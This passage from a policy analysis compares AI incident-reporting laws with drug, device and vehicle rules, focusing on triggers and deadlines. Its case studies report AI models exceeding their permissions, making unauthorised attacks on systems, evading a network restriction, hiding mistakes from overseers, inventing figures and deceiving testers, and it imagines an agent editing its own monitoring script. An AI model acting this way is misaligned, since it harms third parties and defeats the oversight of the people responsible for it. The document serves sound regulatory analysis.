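- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, much as in the rules for drug trials. The cybersecurity category, which BCLP also describes, comes closest to covering an event without a victim. It could include the theft of a model's weights, which in California would count only if someone was injured. But a breach must have happened, so a model's tendency to look for security flaws would not qualify.

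Other parts of the Code resemble drug reporting. Signatories recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", and they must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the reason for keeping records before anything goes wrong: relevant information is often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time the company learns of the incident.

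Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report once it has established that the system was probably involved, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or for an infringement that affects people in several countries. The first report can be incomplete.

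The AI Act allows much larger fines than the American laws do. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. Member states set the penalties for breaches of Article 73.

### When a new propensity requires a new Model Report

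The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires signatories to report findings that have not harmed anyone. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model's capabilities and propensities, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and includes all test results relevant to understanding those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

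The company must update the report if it later has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its explanation of why the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's propensities, a near miss involving the same or a similar model, and evidence that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A new propensity therefore requires an update only if it is serious enough to undermine that explanation.

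Suppose the company in the earlier example told the AI Office that its agent exceeded its permissions in fewer than one test run in 1,000, and relied on this figure to show that the risk was acceptable. After release, the company finds that the rate is six in 1,000. If further training caused the increase, the model's propensities have changed. If the agent always behaved this way and the first tests missed it, the original assessment was inaccurate. Either would be grounds for updating the report. If the company had never relied on the figure, and its other safeguards made the behaviour harmless, it could reasonably leave the report unchanged.

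The deadline for updating is loose. The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. It must also redo the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still valid, and this could take weeks. The company then has five business days from confirming the new version to give the AI Office access to it. The rule is stricter when the update is needed because the company plans to release a modified version of the model, since it must then finish the assessment and the update before the release.

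Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools have not changed. This is the nearest European equivalent to the periodic reports in drug law. The duty to revise the Model Report is more like the duty to report laboratory findings during drug trials. In both systems, officials can ask whether new evidence has undermined a document the company wrote earlier. The main difference is that the trial sponsor reports the finding itself within 15 days, while the AI developer reports a completed revision.

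### Acknowledged borrowing and federal law

Few of these similarities can be shown to come from borrowing. SB 53's findings praise the California working group's principles, which included adverse-event reporting. This link is indirect at most, because the findings do not mention drugs or vehicles, or explain why lawmakers chose 15 days. The European Commission's draft guidance says that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD's reporting framework.

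The American laws borrowed from each other. Andrews quotes a statement that New York's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework", and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on both. The three laws share so much wording that a weakness in the deception clause affects all three states.

There could eventually be a single national rule. Pozza, Scott and White, writing for Wiley, note that New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's preference for federal legislation over differing state laws. All three states have prepared for this by letting developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting standard instead, once state officials have designated it. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept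 only a federal standard that also required independent audits.

The public cannot yet judge how well the state laws are working. Unlike NHTSA's crash reports, incident reports in all three states are exempt from public records laws. Officials will instead produce annual summaries without companies' names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### The duties compared

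| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident report | Three kinds of harm, or deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York: incident report | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million, then $3 million |
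| Illinois: incident report | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million, then $3 million |
| All three states: internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The same state office or agency | Same as for incidents |
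| EU Article 55, with the Code's deadlines | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Two to 15 days from awareness | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Two to 15 days from awareness | National market surveillance authority | Set by member states |
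| EU Code: Model Report update | Case for accepting the risk materially undermined, for example by a changed propensity | A reasonable time, then five business days from confirmation | AI Office | None under the Code itself; fines for breaching Article 55 may apply |

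## Whether a finding should be reportable before anyone is harmed

Most of the duties in that table apply only after harm occurs. A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in a test can usually keep it to itself, unless the finding fits the narrow deception clause or undermines a Model Report. Some older safety laws require companies to report before harm occurs, and they give an idea of what a similar rule for AI would catch and where it would fail.

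### The case for waiting for harm

Harm is comparatively easy to recognise. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death, so a company has little room to dispute whether one occurred. A finding that an agent exceeded its permissions is harder to establish, because somebody has to decide what the permissions were and whether the test made them clear.

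In 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden on companies. It had recently narrowed its order to the kinds of report that most often informed its investigations, and it could learn of other problems from complaints and the press. There could be many near misses to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. If that ratio held on the roads, the 9,000 or so first crash reports that NHTSA expects each year would imply about 2.7 million near misses.

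Requiring reports only after harm has occurred also limits a company's discretion, as Gailmard and colleagues point out in arguing for reports triggered by actual events. The developer chooses which tests to run, how to word the prompts and what to count as a failure, but those choices don't affect whether a customer's files have disappeared.

Companies have exploited vague requirements to disclose problems before they cause harm. Wei and Heim describe research on NHTSA investigations where it was unclear what documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over. Some manufacturers denied there was a defect, gave confusing answers or insisted that the problem was unrelated to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problem NHTSA had identified.

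Test results can also mislead, because testers set out to provoke bad behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. In 29.2% of runs the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected what it did. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

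A persistent tester can get almost any model to do something it shouldn't. If every such result required a report, officials would constantly receive reports they would never act on.

Kolt and colleagues, who favour reporting, warn that a legal obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A developer can avoid finding a dangerous tendency by not testing for it, but that won't prevent the tendency from injuring someone. If companies tested less, both the regulator and the engineers who could have corrected the flaw would have less information.

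### The case for reporting findings

The argument for waiting is strongest when early harms are small and numerous enough to learn from. Analysts of drug reports commonly want at least three cases before they investigate a possible reaction, but waiting for three catastrophes would be unacceptable. If developers had to report only after harm on the scale that California calls catastrophic, the first report could come after the disaster that reporting was meant to prevent.

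Smaller failures, such as an agent deleting one customer's files, may give some warning. But a reporting requirement triggered only by catastrophic harm would also exclude these failures, and some tendencies may not produce any. For example, a model that deceives its operators only when it has a lot to gain could behave well for months.

The developer may also be the only one who knows about a dangerous behaviour. Parents and police officers can see a robotaxi drive past a school bus, but nobody outside a laboratory can see a model conceal its actions in a test. Kolt and colleagues therefore want developers to report the results of safety evaluations from before and after release, near misses, and evidence that a system can deceive or manipulate people. They expect compulsory reporting of evaluation results to discourage some developers from rushing at the expense of safety but to make others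 less willing to test, and they provide no measurements of which effect is larger.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest AI models to give the US government the results of their red-team tests, whatever those results were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a rule avoids much of the argument over what counts as dangerous, because companies do not have to classify a result before sending it. Kolt and colleagues ask whether developers should report at fixed times, such as a set number of days before release, or when a model crosses a risk threshold, which may be harder to define. Fixed times suit routine results but are less useful for a serious finding made the week after a report is filed.

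Researchers have recently begun to write about "flaw disclosure", which means reporting a fault in an AI system before it causes an incident. Wei and Heim, who cite work on it by Longpre and colleagues and by Cattell and colleagues, warn that reports of flaws could overwhelm a reporting system, especially if most are ordinary product complaints. They also contrast AI with computer security, where a company can often patch a vulnerability. Safety failures in AI are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself, so a report about one may stay useful for longer.

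Wei and Heim find agreement among researchers that companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, since no harm occurred. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to test results. Kolt and colleagues suggest "safe harbors" to protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. These would reduce the incentive to avoid testing, but would not protect a company's reputation.

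### Laboratory findings and device malfunctions

The sponsor of a drug trial must already report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people. The rule also addresses part of the complaint about contrived tests. The example in the eCFR is significant organ damage "at or near the expected human exposure", so damage in a rat given a thousand times the human dose would not ordinarily count.

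Drug companies keep testing despite this duty because they need animal and laboratory results before they may start trials in people. American law imposes no comparable testing requirement on AI developers. The precedent shows that a duty to report findings can work where testing is compulsory, but it is weaker evidence about an industry in which companies decide how much to test.

Medical device law offers a reporting trigger for products already on sale. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a report within 30 days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies if a device has malfunctioned and the same fault, if it happened again in that device or a similar one, would be "likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury".

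Suppose a hospital technician finds that an infusion pump has delivered ten times the set dose into an empty container, with no patient connected. The manufacturer must still report the fault, because it could kill a patient if it happened again. The duty to report does not depend on whether a patient happened to be connected when the pump failed.

Information from any source can trigger the duty to report. The parallel rule for importers, who report malfunctions to the manufacturer, expressly includes what they learn through their "own research, testing, evaluation, servicing, or maintenance", according to eCFR. The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause, and the FDA treats anything the company could learn by testing the device as information it reasonably knows. An AI developer under the same rule could not claim ignorance of a problem it would have found by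 rerunning a worrying task.

The word "likely" is open to argument, and the FDA's guidance answers a separate question about it. The *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* from UTMB, a Texas medical university, treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence "is not remote". That is a much lower threshold than "more likely than not", though a university's policy is only modest evidence of what the law requires.

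Two features would limit the rule's value for AI. It covers only marketed devices, and it depends on the idea of a malfunction, which in device law means a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A developer may have no specification for how a model should behave in an unforeseen situation, or may even have trained the model to do what later looks dangerous.

### How the recall duty reached driving behaviour

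In October 2020 Tesla released a feature that let cars with its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The driver had to switch the feature on, and it worked only if visibility was good enough, the car detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Tesla stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) that it knew of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports connected with the feature.

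Tesla therefore had no crash to report under NHTSA's order and no claims to count under the TREAD Act. But Insurance Journal reported that discussion of the feature on social media led NHTSA to question the company. NHTSA and Tesla met on 10 and 19 January 2022. The next day Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature through a software update.

The cars had done what Tesla designed them to do, so their behaviour would have been hard to call a malfunction. Vehicle law still covered it because Congress told NHTSA to protect the public from unreasonable risk due to a vehicle's "design, construction, or performance". A bad design is enough, even if nobody has crashed. This matters for AI because a dangerous tendency can be a side effect of something the developer wanted, such as persistence in finishing a task.

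Waymo's school-bus recall concerned behaviour the company had not intended, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions, and the software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. Those cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

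Field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, 71 days after the first case, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. There had been no collisions, but police had issued 12 citations. The board's evidence included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, which might have supported doing nothing.

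Outsiders had acted before Waymo's decision. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. The Austin school district recorded 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to reassure it about software updates.

Waymo has since recalled vehicles on varying amounts of evidence. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove slowly into floodwater on a 40 mph road. Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records. Waymo took longer to decide on a recall over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, and Waymo decided on that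 recall on 8 June.

These cases make NHTSA's refusal to collect near misses a weaker argument for waiting until AI causes harm. The agency could limit its order to crashes because, as it noted in the same document, manufacturers must report safety defects whether or not a crash has occurred. Developers of general-purpose AI in the United States have no equivalent duty, so if lawmakers copied only the crash order, developers would not have to report dangerous behaviour until it caused harm.

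The recall duty has its own weakness, since it starts only when the company or NHTSA decides that there is a defect. Tesla decided this 15 months after releasing the rolling stop, and only once NHTSA had begun to ask about it. NHTSA also used its own tests to find the problems behind a larger Tesla recall in 2023, which covered 362,758 vehicles. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla knew of no deaths or injuries. Dangerous driving happens in public, and NHTSA can test a car that anyone can buy. An AI regulator would be much less likely to notice a tendency that a developer had seen only in its own tests.

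### The permissions example and GPT-6.1 Astra

The constructed agent exceeded its permissions in 12 of 2,000 test runs, and its managers judged this a serious flaw. Whether they would have to report it depends almost entirely on which reporting trigger lawmakers chose. A rule triggered only by harm would not require a report. A defect rule would require one once the managers judged the flaw serious. Under a malfunction rule, it would depend on how customers use the agent, because an unauthorised action is far more likely to injure someone in a hospital's prescribing system than in a company's calendar. The rule for laboratory findings would require a report if the result was serious enough to change how the company ran or described the agent, for example by restricting its access to customers' files.

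In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that testers had authorised, without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

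Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when doing so was unsafe. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", a tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. The model does not appear to have harmed anyone outside the company. These are propensity findings of the kind at issue, and they were serious enough for OpenAI to drop a planned product.

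The table shows how each trigger would apply to both cases if lawmakers adapted the drug, device and vehicle rules to AI with as few changes as possible.

| Trigger | Agent that exceeded its permissions | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm (marketed drugs, NHTSA's crash order, EU serious incidents) | No report | No report |
| Quarterly counts under the TREAD Act | No report, unless the counts include test results | No report, unless the counts include test results |
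| Deception clause in California, New York and Illinois | No report, because it deceived nobody | Probably no report, if the tests were designed to elicit deception |
| EU Model Report | Update due only if the finding undermines the case for accepting the risk | No report due before release |
| Vehicle defect | Report due once the company decides the flaw is a safety defect | No report, because no customer has the model |
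| Device malfunction | Report due if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone | No report, because the model is not on the market |
| Laboratory findings in drug trials | Report due if the result suggests a significant risk | Report due, since the findings stopped the release |

Only the rule for laboratory findings clearly covers GPT-6.1 Astra. The authorities have reason to hear about a model even after it is cancelled, because OpenAI intends to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, and to investigate the root cause. Other developers may also be making the same trade-off between persistence and restraint. The public learned of the findings because OpenAI chose to discuss them with a newspaper.

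A model can also cause trouble before release. Mint describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, still in training and supposedly cut off from the internet, got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A reporting requirement that applied only once a model was on sale would not cover this incident.

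### The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception

SB 53's deception clause applies only to behaviour outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and New York and Illinois copied the exclusion. One sensible reason for it is that red-teamers are supposed to make models misbehave, and a company that had to report an incident each time they succeeded would have an incentive to employ fewer of them. It would also be odd to call a successful test an incident.

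The exclusion nevertheless leaves out much of the best evidence. A test built to detect deception records the model's actions, its reports to overseers and how often the two differed. In ordinary use, a developer may notice a successful deception late or never. If the model in the earlier example had edited its monitoring script in a deception test, the company would have had a full record of the event but no duty to report it, although it might have had to report the same edit, on much thinner evidence, if it had happened during routine maintenance.

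The company also decides what each test is for. Modern evaluations often give a model a long task and score several things at once, such as whether it succeeded, stayed within its permissions and described its work honestly. If honesty is one of the scores, a developer could argue that the whole test was designed to elicit deception. A regulator could reply that the task was an ordinary programming job and that nobody had provoked the model. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't describe its tests in enough detail to show which argument is right.

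The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception would not have covered OpenAI's incident of 20 September, because it happened during a training run. The company would still have had to decide whether evading a network restriction counted as deceiving the developer, and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Lawmakers could keep protecting testers without fully exempting their results from reporting. They could leave test findings out of the definition of an incident but require developers to report serious ones separately, with no penalty for the behaviour itself. Or they could end the exemption when the behaviour reappears in a test not designed to provoke it. Under either rule, developers would still be free to provoke a model, but they could not withhold a result just by labelling it a test.

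### Where to set the threshold

A duty to report every bad result would be unworkable, so a trigger based on findings needs to separate serious findings from trivial ones. Severity is the obvious first test, and the device rule's question about recurrence is a good way to judge it. Even a small risk per action adds up when a model is widely used. Suppose customers give the constructed agent 100,000 tasks a day and it exceeds its permissions in 0.6% of them, the same rate as in the tests. It would exceed them 600 times a day, and if one in 10,000 of those actions did serious damage, there would be a serious case about every 17 days.

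The calculation depends on how customers use the model, which is hard to know for a general-purpose system. A rule could instead name behaviours that are alarming in almost any setting. Kolt and colleagues do something similar, listing deception, power-seeking and self-replication among the things developers should report. A list is easier to apply, but it will omit whatever its drafters did not foresee.

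Reproducibility separates a tendency from a fluke, but a badly chosen test for it would penalise developers that test thoroughly. If a rule required a report after three failures, and a model failed once in 1,000 runs on average, a developer that ran 2,000 tests would have about a 32% chance of having to report. A developer that ran 200 would have about a 0.1% chance.

A threshold based on the rate is fairer if it allows for uncertainty. Twelve failures in 2,000 runs suggest a true rate between roughly 0.3% and 1.1%, using a standard 95% interval. One failure in 200 runs gives a similar observed rate, 0.5%, but the interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.8%. If the law required a report only when the whole interval lay above 0.2%, the developer with 2,000 runs would have to report and the developer with 200 would not. Such a rule therefore needs a minimum number of runs. The gravest behaviour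 should be reportable after a single occurrence, just as Waymo acted after a single car entered a flood.

A finding should carry more weight when the test is more realistic. The drug rule refers to expected human exposure, and a reasonable counterpart for AI is whether the model had the tools, instructions and safeguards it would have in use. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra were unrealistic on safeguards, because OpenAI's were switched off. But some of the results are hard to dismiss. Eastern Eye reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway, and that in some runs it attacked simulated targets after testers had told it that anything unlisted was off limits.

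Requiring reports only of findings from realistic tests would also be risky, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual as well as worse. A developer could also avoid the duty to report by keeping its tests artificial. It would be safer to require the developer to describe the test conditions and let the regulator give the result less weight.

Requiring findings to be new would do the most to reduce the number of reports. If every model misbehaves to some extent, a report is useful when it shows that a model does something its developer has not disclosed, or does something already disclosed noticeably more often. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% in AISI's simulations would qualify as such an increase. But novelty cannot be the only condition, because a developer could then publish a long list of alarming tendencies at release and never have to send an urgent report about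 any of them.

Whether a model is in use matters more for how urgently a company must respond than for whether it must report the finding. A severe tendency in a released model may call for immediate restrictions, while the same tendency in a model confined to a sealed laboratory leaves time to investigate. Access to live systems would be a better dividing line than release, because companies use unreleased models internally and the model in OpenAI's September incident reached the internet during training.

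The developer's own response may be the most practical evidence that a finding matters. Drug sponsors can judge whether to report a laboratory result by asking whether it would lead them to change the trial. An AI rule could similarly require a report when a developer delays a release, withdraws a feature or adds a restriction for safety reasons. Officials could check such decisions against emails and release plans without having to settle how dangerous the model was. However, a company might hesitate to act if doing so would trigger a report, so the rule would also have to cover severe findings that the company had not acted on.

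## How long the deadline should be and when it should start

A reporting deadline's starting point can matter more than its length, because a deadline that starts when a company makes a decision doesn't limit how long the company takes to decide.

### One finding, several due dates

In the constructed example, a monitor flags the agent's behaviour on day 0, engineers confirm it on day 6, and managers judge it a serious flaw on day 20. Suppose the finding met the trigger under each of the older systems, and a drug sponsor would have made its determination when the engineers confirmed the behaviour. The last column shows the results if the company takes twice as long, confirming the behaviour on day 12 and judging it a serious flaw on day 40.

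| Rule | Starting point | Report due | Due if the company takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash order: five days | Unverified notice | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| Marketed drugs: 15 days | Receipt of the information | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| Drug trials: 15 days | Determination that the finding qualifies | Day 21 | Day 27 |
| Vehicle defects: five working days | Defect determination | Day 27 | Day 47 |
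| TREAD Act: quarterly return | End of the quarter | Between day 60 and about day 150 | The same |

The crash order and the defect rule both allow five days, although the defect rule counts only working days. Their due dates are 22 days apart, 20 of them because the two deadlines start at different points. A slow company gains another 20 days under the defect rule but none under the crash order. The date of the quarterly return doesn't depend on the company's speed either, but the time allowed depends on luck, because a company can take about three months longer to report an alert that arrives on the first day of a quarter than one that arrives on the last.

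A shorter deadline can produce a later report if the count starts later. New York allows 72 hours, but if a company could count them from its managers' decision, the report would be due on day 23, eight days after a drug maker would have had to file. Illinois counts its 72 hours from a reasonable belief. The engineers' work would probably give the company that belief, so the report would be due on day 9. California's 15 days from "discovery" could end on day 15, day 21 or day 35, depending on which of the three events counts as the discovery.

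Starting the deadline at reasonable belief is a useful compromise. Officials can look at what the engineers knew on a given day and ask whether a sensible person would have been convinced, so a company can't delay the deadline by postponing a meeting. But officials would be judging with hindsight, and a company could fairly reply that the evidence looked weaker at the time.

### Do companies meet the deadlines?

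The best evidence comes from medicine. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined more than 1.6 million first reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014, all subject to the 15-day limit. According to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), 160,383 of them, or 9.94%, arrived late.

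Reports of deaths were late more often than others. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, breaks the delays down:

| Time from receipt to report | Patient died | Patient did not die |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 90 days | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| More than 90 days | Almost 6% | 4% |

About 12% of reports of deaths missed the 15-day deadline, compared with about 9% of other reports. The researchers suggest that companies may take extra time to verify deaths before reporting them, which the rule doesn't allow. Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Some Adverse Events Not Reported in Regulated Time Frame To FDA*, adds that the study can't show whether 15 days is the right length. Marinovic said more bluntly that either the rule is unreasonable or the FDA enforces it weakly.

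The figures suggest that enforcement is weak. Companies met the deadline in nine cases out of ten, so it isn't impossibly short. Almost 40,000 reports took more than six months and would have missed a 30-day limit too. Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published the study, said that no company had faced disciplinary action for late reports, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. The true share of late reports may be higher than 10%, because companies themselves record when they first received the information, and the FDA has sent warning letters about false dates.

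Both the researchers and Redberg favoured having more reports go straight to the FDA instead of through the manufacturer. That would help little with a propensity found in an internal test, because no one outside the company sees the result.

Even perfect compliance would leave a long delay, because the 15 days start only when the company hears of the case. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from the start of a patient's reaction to the report reaching the FDA. For three drugs with reactions that were already known, the median was between 99 and 126 days. For three drugs with reactions that nobody had yet recognised, it was between 173 and 328 days. Once the FDA had issued advice about those three drugs, the medians fell to between 16 and 87 days. Six drugs are a small sample, and they differ in other ways, but the pattern makes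 sense because people are slow to report something they don't know to look for. Reports of a new tendency in an AI model are likely to be slow for the same reason.

### Tesla's late crash reports

The crash order has a stricter starting point, but it has also had problems. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Some came in a single batch and others one by one. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

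*US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes NHTSA's aims of establishing the cause and extent of the delays and assessing Tesla's remedy. NHTSA sent Tesla a letter in September, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (NHTSA, 2025), and wrote again on 10 October. The outcome is unconfirmed, so the case is evidence that reports were late but does not prove a violation.

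The deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash, not when the crash happens. If Tesla's cars failed to send the data, Tesla may have had no notice and may not have missed the deadline. If the data reached its servers and nobody looked at them, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had received information from an "internal" source and that the five days had begun. A rule for AI developers would also have to specify whether data that nobody has reviewed count as notice.

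### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave to parliament:

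| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the site and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
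| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the site offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 93 |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 55 days. It found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would not have helped during that period, though a duty to monitor agents with internet access might have.

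The next 29 days are harder to excuse. If a five-day limit had started from unverified notice, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August. The 15-day limit for drug makers would have ended on 27 August. The website stayed online with its flaw until 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email it eventually sent had five paragraphs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for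 Australia* (2026).

OpenAI's policy still leaves the starting point to its own judgement. In October Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* notes that he did not commit to a timetable. This promise can be weaker than a five-day deadline, because a company that needs a month to become confident can keep it and still report a month late. Lehane also said that OpenAI would support rules on reporting, with governments setting their own deadlines.

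No AI law appears to have set a deadline for reporting this breach. California's law was in force but does not appear to have applied, because nobody was killed or injured and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI itself. The laws in New York and Illinois had not taken effect. The European Commission's Code of Practice might have required OpenAI to update a Model Report if the breach undermined the company's case for accepting the risk of a similar model on sale, but that duty has no fixed date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, found the same gap after an incident on a German wiki involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI had signed the Code, but the Code's deadlines did not cover that kind of event. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though its government hopes to introduce one in 2027. A briefing for the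 responsible minister described the breach as having no regulatory implications.

The government lost time as well. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. If companies face a short deadline, the recipient must therefore be ready to act on their reports.

### Other delays in 2026

In the Hugging Face case, the victim found out first. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), by OpenAI, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. That was seven days after the attack ended, a much shorter delay than in the Medicare case, and Hugging Face's announcement may well have helped. The full technical report followed on 26 August, so waiting for it before telling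 anyone would have added another 37 days.

California's deception clause comes closer to covering this attack, because the agents had escaped a closed test environment. But the clause applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI and the risk of catastrophe was materially greater. If both conditions were met and the attack was discovered on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. Since the state doesn't publish such reports, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

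Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, with some breaches as early as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The earliest breach therefore happened at least three months before the announcement. It is unclear how long Anthropic had known, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* describes the discovery as recent. The same article reports that Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login details, but it doesn't say that this happened in a test, and it gives no dates from which to calculate a delay. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

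The clearest dates belong to six smaller incidents that OpenAI published on 16 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company discovered them:

| Behaviour | Discovered | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into its summaries of tasks | 9 August | 38 |
| Models in training wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users | 9 July | 69 |
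| A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it had failed to find | 25 May | 114 |

In another incident, also discovered on 25 May, a model uploaded a file to the internet to cite as a source. This seems to be the incident that The Indian Express dates to October 2025, so OpenAI would have taken about seven months to notice it.

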